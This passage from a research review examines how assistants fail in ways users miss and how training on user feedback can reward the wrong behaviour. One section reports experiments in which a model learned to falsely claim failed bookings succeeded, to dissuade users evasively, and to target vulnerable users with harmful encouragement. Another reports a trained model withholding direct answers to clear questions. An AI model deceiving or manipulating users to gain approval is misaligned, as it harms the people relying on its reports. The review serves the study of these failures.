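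Gooding and Grefenstette also describe a "coherently wrong" pattern: satisfaction was especially low when the conversation stayed on topic but the replies became less relevant. The traveller's conversation might fit this pattern. But they picked it from a large set of possible combinations, so it needs testing on new data. Some of the simpler relationships are also hard to interpret. For example, they write that greater cohesion is linked to higher satisfaction, but the coefficient in their results is negative.

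The method doesn't need to store the text to detect a conversation that keeps returning to the same points, and it considers all the turns together. But it predicts satisfaction, so it would miss a wrong promise of €80 if the traveller accepted it. Some of the measurements also require a written goal, which live users rarely provide.

### Failures that look acceptable

In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked users to search their recent chats for disappointing replies, to find out which failures people notice. After cleaning, the data covered 94 people and 377 replies from GPT-3.5. Participants could choose several reasons why each reply disappointed them and rated how much each had bothered them, from 1 to 10.

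| Reason | Share of reasons given | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the user wanted | 32% | 5.6 |
| Too general or unoriginal | 21% | 5.1 |
| Unsuitable length, format or tone | 20% | 6.1 |
| Wrong or inconsistent information | 16% | 6.5 |
| Refusal | 5% | 6.4 |
| Unclear reasoning | 5% | 4.8 |
| Harmful or biased content | 1% | 6.3 |

Kim and colleagues report that the person tried to fix the problem in 66 per cent of cases, which means that in about 34 per cent they didn't try. They also report that 58 per cent of the attempts worked, which would leave 62 per cent of cases unresolved. This is slightly inconsistent with their report that 72 per cent of the dissatisfaction remained unresolved, but by either figure most of the problems remained.

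People can report only the failures they notice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for unnoticed failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label the conversations, and it found a failure in 63 per cent. In 79 per cent of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

The 79 per cent figure includes conversations in which the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the reply. These made up 63 per cent of all conversations. In longer conversations, 50 per cent of failures were invisible, so that is the better figure for them. Potts and Sudhof's figures suggest that one-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, though they argue otherwise. Nearly all of the 13,189 visible failures must come from longer conversations. If those are half of the failures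 there, longer conversations contain only about 13,200 of the 49,368 invisible ones.

The labels also come from models. Two labelling models agreed well on whether a failure was visible when both read the same summary of each conversation (kappa 0.84), but less well when they read the transcripts themselves (kappa 0.62).

To see whether newer models still fail in these ways, the researchers had several of them answer 2,000 of the opening messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. The next table compares some of the problems in the original replies with those in replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026. The last column gives the agreement between labelling models.

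| Problem | Original replies | Sonnet 4.6 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered without clarifying | 39.5% | 21.7% | 0.21 |
| Made an unstated assumption | 15.8% | 10.0% | 0.20 |
| Drifted off topic | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.42 |
| Gave more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% | 0.10 |

With kappas this low, the percentages are rough. But together with the earlier studies, they give us some evidence about five ways an assistant can fail while its replies look acceptable.

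**Answering the wrong need** was the most common complaint in the study by Kim and colleagues. It was also among the three most common invisible failures that Potts and Sudhof found, especially in creative writing. An annotator who misreads the request in the same way as the assistant would plausibly approve the reply, though neither study tested this.

**Not asking a necessary question.** Newer models seem to make this mistake less often, although the label doesn't establish that a question was necessary. The headache that GPT-4o mistook for a migraine in the Oxford trial is a clearer example. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when users responded to a disappointing reply by spelling out what they wanted, this solved the problem 67 per cent of the time. So users often had the missing information, and a question might have brought it out sooner.

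An assistant may drop a constraint that the user gave earlier. For example, the traveller may mention the booking site in her first message and get a reply to her third that ignores it. The best evidence comes from Laban and colleagues, who studied requests revealed piece by piece. Potts and Sudhof have a label for conversations that lose the user's requirements, but agreement on it was low, with a kappa of about 0.3. Their test of newer models used single messages, so it couldn't detect a dropped constraint.

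**Repeating a failed fix.** A user reports that a formula doesn't work, and the assistant sends nearly the same formula again. This failure has the strongest support from users' own ratings. Gooding and Grefenstette found that repetition was associated with lower satisfaction in the conversations they studied, particularly in troubleshooting. Potts and Sudhof found such loops fairly rare. A reward model may well detect them, since the failed attempt is part of its input.

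An assistant can bury the answer a user needs. In the Oxford trial, many participants failed to name a correct condition that had appeared in their conversation. A fifth of the complaints collected by Kim and colleagues fell into a category that covers length and format but also tone. Newer models may give people more than they asked for, but there was little agreement between the labelling models on when this had happened.

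These studies show that the failures occur and that users often don't report them. None of the studies scored the failed replies with a reward model, so they don't show that reward models rate such replies highly. The RM-Bench Hard results are the closest evidence of that, but they concern wrong answers written in an attractive style. A team has to check how its own reward model scores the five failures above.

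### Auditing the disagreements

The check is to compare reward scores with outcomes and examine the conversations where they disagree. Suppose a railway has 1,000 conversations, each with one need, and has verified whether each need was met.

It can't sort the conversations by raw reward score because of the missing constant. Instead, it can generate eight other replies at each turn and count how many of them score lower than the one the user received. All nine replies belong to the same conversation so far, so the constant cancels. If the assistant's replies beat more than half of the alternatives on average, the conversation counts as high-reward. These numbers are invented:

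| | Need met | Need not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Low reward | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The reward model is informative, since users got what they needed in 70 per cent of high-reward conversations and 50 per cent of the others. But 180 of the 380 failures (47 per cent) had a high reward, so a team that reviewed only low-reward conversations would miss them.

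The team then reads a random 100 of the 180 high-reward failures to find out what went wrong. It should read 100 of the low-reward failures too, because a cause that is common in the first group may be just as common in the second.

Two people can follow the method that Kim and colleagues used to classify users' tactics. Each person reads the conversations and describes what they find in their own words, then the two merge their descriptions into a shared list of causes. They go through the conversations again with that list until they agree. They should have the ticket details but not the reward scores. It also helps to mix in some unmarked successful conversations, since people who know that a conversation failed will easily find a fault in it. If the assistant also asked nothing about tickets in most of the successful conversations, its failure to ask may not be what caused the others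 to fail.

Suppose they find these main causes:

| Main cause | High-reward failures (of 100) | Low-reward failures (of 100) | Share with a high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't ask a necessary question | 34 | 12 | 72% |
| Answered the wrong need | 22 | 17 | 54% |
| Gave convincing but wrong information | 18 | 15 | 52% |
| Dropped an earlier constraint | 9 | 14 | 37% |
| Buried the answer | 8 | 9 | 44% |
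| Repeated a failed fix | 4 | 25 | 13% |
| Something else | 5 | 8 | 36% |

The last column scales the samples up to all 380 failures. For missing questions, 34 per cent of the 180 high-reward failures is about 61 conversations, and 12 per cent of the other 200 is 24. So 61 of 85, or 72 per cent, had a high reward, compared with 47 per cent of all failures. This reward model is particularly poor at detecting missing questions, though it detects most repeated fixes. The samples are too small to tell us much about causes that appear only eight or nine times.

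If a language-model judge had labeled the outcomes, the team would first have to remove its mistakes. With the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70 from the earlier example, the judge would mark 168 high-reward conversations as failures. Only 126 of these would be real failures, so a quarter of the marked conversations would have no failure to explain. The judge would also miss another 54 real failures, which are likely to include the most convincing wrong answers.

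The team can then test the reward model directly. For each of the 34 conversations with a missing question, someone writes the question the assistant should have asked, and the reward model scores both that question and the reply the user received. If the original reply scores higher in 28 of the 34, the reward model favors explanations over the questions these users needed. If the questions usually score higher, the reward model isn't at fault. The assistant may never have tried asking during training, so there was no question to reward.

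## Training on conversation outcomes

If an audit finds that an assistant rarely asks necessary questions, the developer needs a training signal that scores a good question above a premature answer. Researchers have looked for one in users' next messages, in model predictions of those messages, and in simulated conversations.

### Learning from complaints

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned complaints into ordinary preference pairs. It used GPT-4o to search 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction adapted from SPUR's lists. About 13 per cent of the conversations contained at least one sign. GPT-4o's labels agreed fairly well with human labels for satisfaction (kappa 0.69) and less well for dissatisfaction (0.50).

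When a user complains, the reply that prompted the complaint becomes the rejected half of a pair. GPT-4o summarises what the user seems to want, such as shorter answers, and writes a new reply with that summary in its instructions. The new reply becomes the preferred half, although the user never sees it. This produced 20,281 pairs. In another version, the model being trained writes both replies, and a judge discards pairs in which the new reply doesn't fit the summary better than the other one.

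Because the traveller complained that she still didn't know whether anyone owed her anything, the list of steps for claiming would become a rejected reply. But GPT-4o, which writes the preferred reply, has no information about which tickets she bought either. It could write a confident guess, and training on that pair would then teach the assistant to guess.

Training on these pairs improved three small models on general benchmarks. Phi 3's win rate, adjusted for length, rose from 24.3 to 34.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4's. Training on GPT-4o's replies to ordinary prompts that no user had complained about also raised it to 32.5 per cent, so most of the gain probably came from learning from a stronger model. For Qwen 2, training on the ordinary prompts gave a slightly better result than training on the complaints.

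Training on complaints made more difference on test cases that also came from dissatisfied users. In those cases, Llama 3 trained on complaints beat Llama 3 trained on ordinary prompts 45.5 per cent of the time and lost 38.8 per cent. When the judge could read the summary of what the user had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8 per cent. GPT-4o had also written those summaries, so this isn't independent evidence that users would have been happier. Shi and colleagues warn that users are about twice as likely to write feedback when dissatisfied, so the pairs may reflect the wishes of a minority.

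Jin and colleagues at Meta had Llama 3.1 8B repair its own replies. They found that in about 27 per cent of user messages in WildChat, the user tries a request again and adds some feedback. The model uses that feedback to rewrite the previous reply, and training favours the rewrite over the original. The model also receives a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which might mention that the user likes statistics.

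To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers kept the users' messages but had Llama regenerate the assistant's replies. The feedback therefore refers to replies that are no longer in the data, much like the user messages that NVIDIA's annotators read.

The next table shows how often a judge, OpenAI's o3 model, preferred the model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones.

| Training | Win rate |
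|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% |

The users' feedback accounts for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain. This is a worthwhile addition and more encouraging than the mixed results Liu, Zhang and Choi got from similar data. In a small study, ten participants preferred the trained model's replies to those of the untrained model 72.6 per cent of the time.

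Nearly all of the gain depended on filtering. The score on the user-based test improved by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. One of the filters discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. If that model scores explanations higher than questions, the filter will discard the rewrite that asks the traveller who sold her the tickets. The user's complaint shows where the conversation failed, but the reward model's scores still determine which rewrites count as improvements.

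Feedback is safer to learn from when it is known to be right. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out a step in a mathematical solution that human annotators had already marked as wrong, but didn't supply the correction. Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent.

### Predicting the reaction

Users don't praise or complain about most replies, so Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, used a language model to estimate how likely praise and complaints would be. They wrote ten favourable and ten unfavourable follow-ups about each of three qualities: whether the reply was understandable, whether it was engaging and whether it followed instructions. Examples are "That makes perfect sense!" and "You didn't adhere to my instructions."

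A language model can calculate the probability of any given text coming next, so nobody has to generate or label a reaction. For each quality, the score is

score = average log-probability of favourable follow-ups − average log-probability of unfavourable ones

and the reply's reward is the average of the three scores. Suppose the two averages are −12 and −14 after the explanation of conditions of carriage, and −15 and −15.5 after a question about who sold the tickets. The explanation scores 2 and the question scores 0.5. The most natural response to the question is something like "a booking site", which isn't on either list, so the score gives the question no credit for obtaining that information.

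Without training on preferences, Llama 3 8B picked the preferred reply in 66.4 per cent of pairs, averaged over eight test sets. Fine-tuning it on 100,000 comments about replies, after GPT-3.5 had reworded the comments to sound like a user's reaction, raised the average to 71.0 per cent. The best conventional reward model scored 76.3 per cent.

The researchers then used the scores to choose preference pairs for training. Llama 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.7 to 35.2 per cent, but the best conventional reward model raised it to 41.4. The method is a cheap substitute for preference ratings, but like them it can reward a wrong answer that sounds right. No real user reacted to any of these replies, and a model could well predict "That makes perfect sense!" after a confident promise of €80, even if the promise was wrong.

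### Averaging over simulated continuations

A question can earn credit for the answer it obtains only if the score includes later turns. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, included them by simulation. Starting from each candidate reply, a user simulator continues the conversation several times, usually for a few turns. The candidate's reward is the average score of these continuations:

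reward = average of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

Task success comes from comparing the final answer with a reference solution. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. A judge scores engagement from 0 to 1.

Suppose a simulated traveller bought both tickets in one purchase from a booking site that had combined them, so the right answer is €140, but she hasn't mentioned the site. The assistant can tell her at once to claim €20 from the railway, or it can ask who sold her the tickets. A judge who sees only this reply might give the answer 0.8 for helpfulness and the question 0.5. These are three invented continuations of each, with a penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens:

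| First reply | What happens next | Success | Length penalty | Engagement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | She accepts it and leaves | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Answer | She mentions the site, and the assistant corrects itself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answer | She mentions the site, and the assistant repeats the answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Question | She names the site and gets the right answer | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
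| Question | She has to check first, then gets the right answer | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Question | She ignores the question, and the assistant guesses | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The immediate answer averages 0.3 and the question averages 0.9, so training makes the question more likely.

Wu and colleagues give a similar example from programming. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested, while the other asked what the user needed. A judge of helpfulness rated the code higher, but the question had the higher average score across simulated continuations of the conversation, by a wide margin when these ran two or three turns ahead.

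With simulated users, this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on difficult mathematics problems from 11.0 to 16.5 per cent and the share of its programs that passed their tests from 9.3 to 13.0 per cent. Instructing the untrained model to ask questions raised these figures to 12.5 and 11.0 per cent. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher and time spent was 10.4 per cent lower with the trained version than with the untrained one.

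The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a test with both ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification in 53 per cent of the ambiguous cases, up from 16. But it failed to answer directly in 28 per cent of the clear cases, up from 10.

The engagement score may be part of the reason. If the traveller had named the booking site in her first message, answering correctly at once would score 1 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1 using the values in the table, while asking an unnecessary question first would score 1 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.5. Without the engagement score, the immediate answer would score higher, at 0.8 against 0.7. The useful question in the original example would still score higher without it, at 0.3 against −0.07. A developer who can check success directly may therefore do better to give engagement little or no weight.

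The rewards also depend on how realistically the simulator behaves. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

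Training against the role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but the improvement disappeared with people. In a study, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing and chose between two assistants' replies at every turn. The assistant trained against the role-player won 51 per cent of the time against the untrained one, while the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58 per cent. On a separate benchmark, using a larger model as the role-player didn't significantly help, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

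CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, but its participants did see a benefit. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two projects used different assistants and rewards, and CollabLLM's participants rated conversations instead of choosing between replies. Still, a developer shouldn't take a rising score in simulation as evidence that people are getting more help.

### When no signal doesn't mean failure

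A company with a live product could train on what its users do instead. For example, it could count a reply as a success if the user copies it. But many satisfied users copy nothing, and people copy some kinds of reply much more often than others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the result of two conditions:

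P(copy) = s × a

where s is the probability that the reply satisfied the user and a is the probability that the user is inclined to act on a satisfying reply of that kind.

Suppose explanations and lists of steps each satisfy 70 per cent of users, and only satisfied users copy replies. If they copy 80 per cent of the lists but only 10 per cent of the explanations, the overall copy rates are 56 and 7 per cent. A reward model that counts every uncopied reply as a failure will score lists eight times as high as explanations. Clarifying questions would score close to zero however useful they were, because hardly anyone copies them.

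The correction estimates how likely it is that an uncopied reply satisfied the user anyway:

P(satisfied | not copied) = s(1 − a) / (1 − sa)

The share of uncopied replies that succeeded is 0.14 / 0.44, or 32 per cent, for lists and 0.63 / 0.93, or 68 per cent, for explanations. In training, an uncopied explanation therefore counts as 0.68 of a success and 0.32 of a failure. Once the copied replies are included, lists and explanations both have a success rate of 70 per cent again. In practice s and a are unknown, so a separate small network estimates each. The method uses their estimates to divide the uncopied replies between success and failure, updates both networks and repeats.

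The corrected model accounted for 31, 52 and 79 per cent of the variation in the true labels on three datasets, compared with 12, 15 and 55 per cent for a model that treated every missing signal as a failure. Accuracy dropped when the researchers prevented the method from learning that some replies are more likely than others to draw signals. The researchers created the signals by hiding labels in existing datasets, so these results don't show how well the correction works on real logs.

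Copy rates alone may not be enough to separate how often replies satisfy users from how often satisfied users copy them. A copy rate of 7 per cent could mean that replies satisfy 70 per cent of users and 10 per cent of those users copy, or that replies satisfy 10 per cent of users and 70 per cent of those users copy. The proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are right. A developer could check them by asking a random sample of users who copied nothing whether they got what they needed. The method also counts every copied reply as satisfactory, even if it was wrong.

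### Learning to manipulate the user

Users' reactions can be dangerous to optimize for, even when the record of them is complete. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They chose situations where a harmful reply could earn a good rating.

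In one of these, a user wants to book a ticket, but the assistant's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The user tends to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentions the error. During training, the assistant increasingly claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to discourage the user from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

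In another, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made as few as 2 per cent of them easily influenced and likely to reward encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly have changed, and the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed either.

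Safeguards helped only in some cases. The researchers mixed in conventional safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training set, but the assistant still learned much of the harmful behaviour in the drug-type conversations. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

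The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the prompts that determined what those users would reward. The researchers also describe one of their four situations as unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how often this would happen in a product. But the model had safety training from the start and nobody told it to deceive anyone, so the results show that a fairly simple training method can lead a model to such strategies when feedback rewards them.

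### Thumbs ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a milder example, but it involved real users. Besides passing a misleading live test, the model had been trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

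For example, suppose the assistant can correctly tell the traveller that nobody owes her anything, or tell her sympathetically that she has a strong case. The main reward model gives the correct reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while predicted thumbs ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 10 per cent of the total, the correct reply scores 0.78 and the flattering one 0.63. If they make up half, the correct reply scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75. With these scores, the flattering reply comes out ahead whenever thumbs have more than 40 per cent of the weight.

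OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report results with only the thumbs ratings removed, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Whether outcomes are harder to flatter

Developers should reward outcomes instead of approval when something outside the conversation records the outcome, because flattering the user doesn't change it. If the reward had come from the booking system, the assistant would have gained nothing by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. A false promise of €80 would also have gone unrewarded if the reward had depended on the railway's decision about the traveller's claim.

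Many signals developers call outcomes are still forms of approval. The methods of Shi, Jin and their colleagues start with what users write, and Zhang's uses a prediction of what they would write, so none would detect the false promise if the traveller believed it. CollabLLM can check success in mathematics and programming because those tasks come with solutions or tests. But the tests have to be thorough, or training can produce convincing but faulty programs, as it did for Wen and colleagues.

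Flattery can win an immediate thumbs-up more easily than long-term satisfaction. If an assistant wrongly promises a traveller compensation, she will know the promise was false once the railway rejects her claim. But if it wrongly tells her that nobody owes her anything, she may never file a claim and so remain satisfied without discovering the mistake.

An assistant can also affect which outcomes can be measured. Suppose 100 passengers ask about refunds and 60 have valid claims, 40 of them obvious. One assistant encourages only the 40 passengers with obvious claims, and all of them succeed. Another encourages 80 passengers to claim, and 60 succeed. A reward based on the share of claims that succeed would favour the first assistant, by 100 per cent to 75, even though that assistant left 20 passengers without money they were owed. To avoid this, the railway would have to check a random sample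 of everyone who asked, including those who never claimed.

Two 2026 projects that learned from real users used easier signals than this. WILDREWARD used written reactions, and the mental-health chatbot Ash used signs that users would return.

Checks like the railway's are slow and expensive, so most training will probably continue to use quicker signals. A developer with only a few hundred verified outcomes can keep them out of training and use them to test each new version. If the reward rises while the rate of verified resolution stays the same, the assistant is probably learning to increase its reward without resolving more users' questions.
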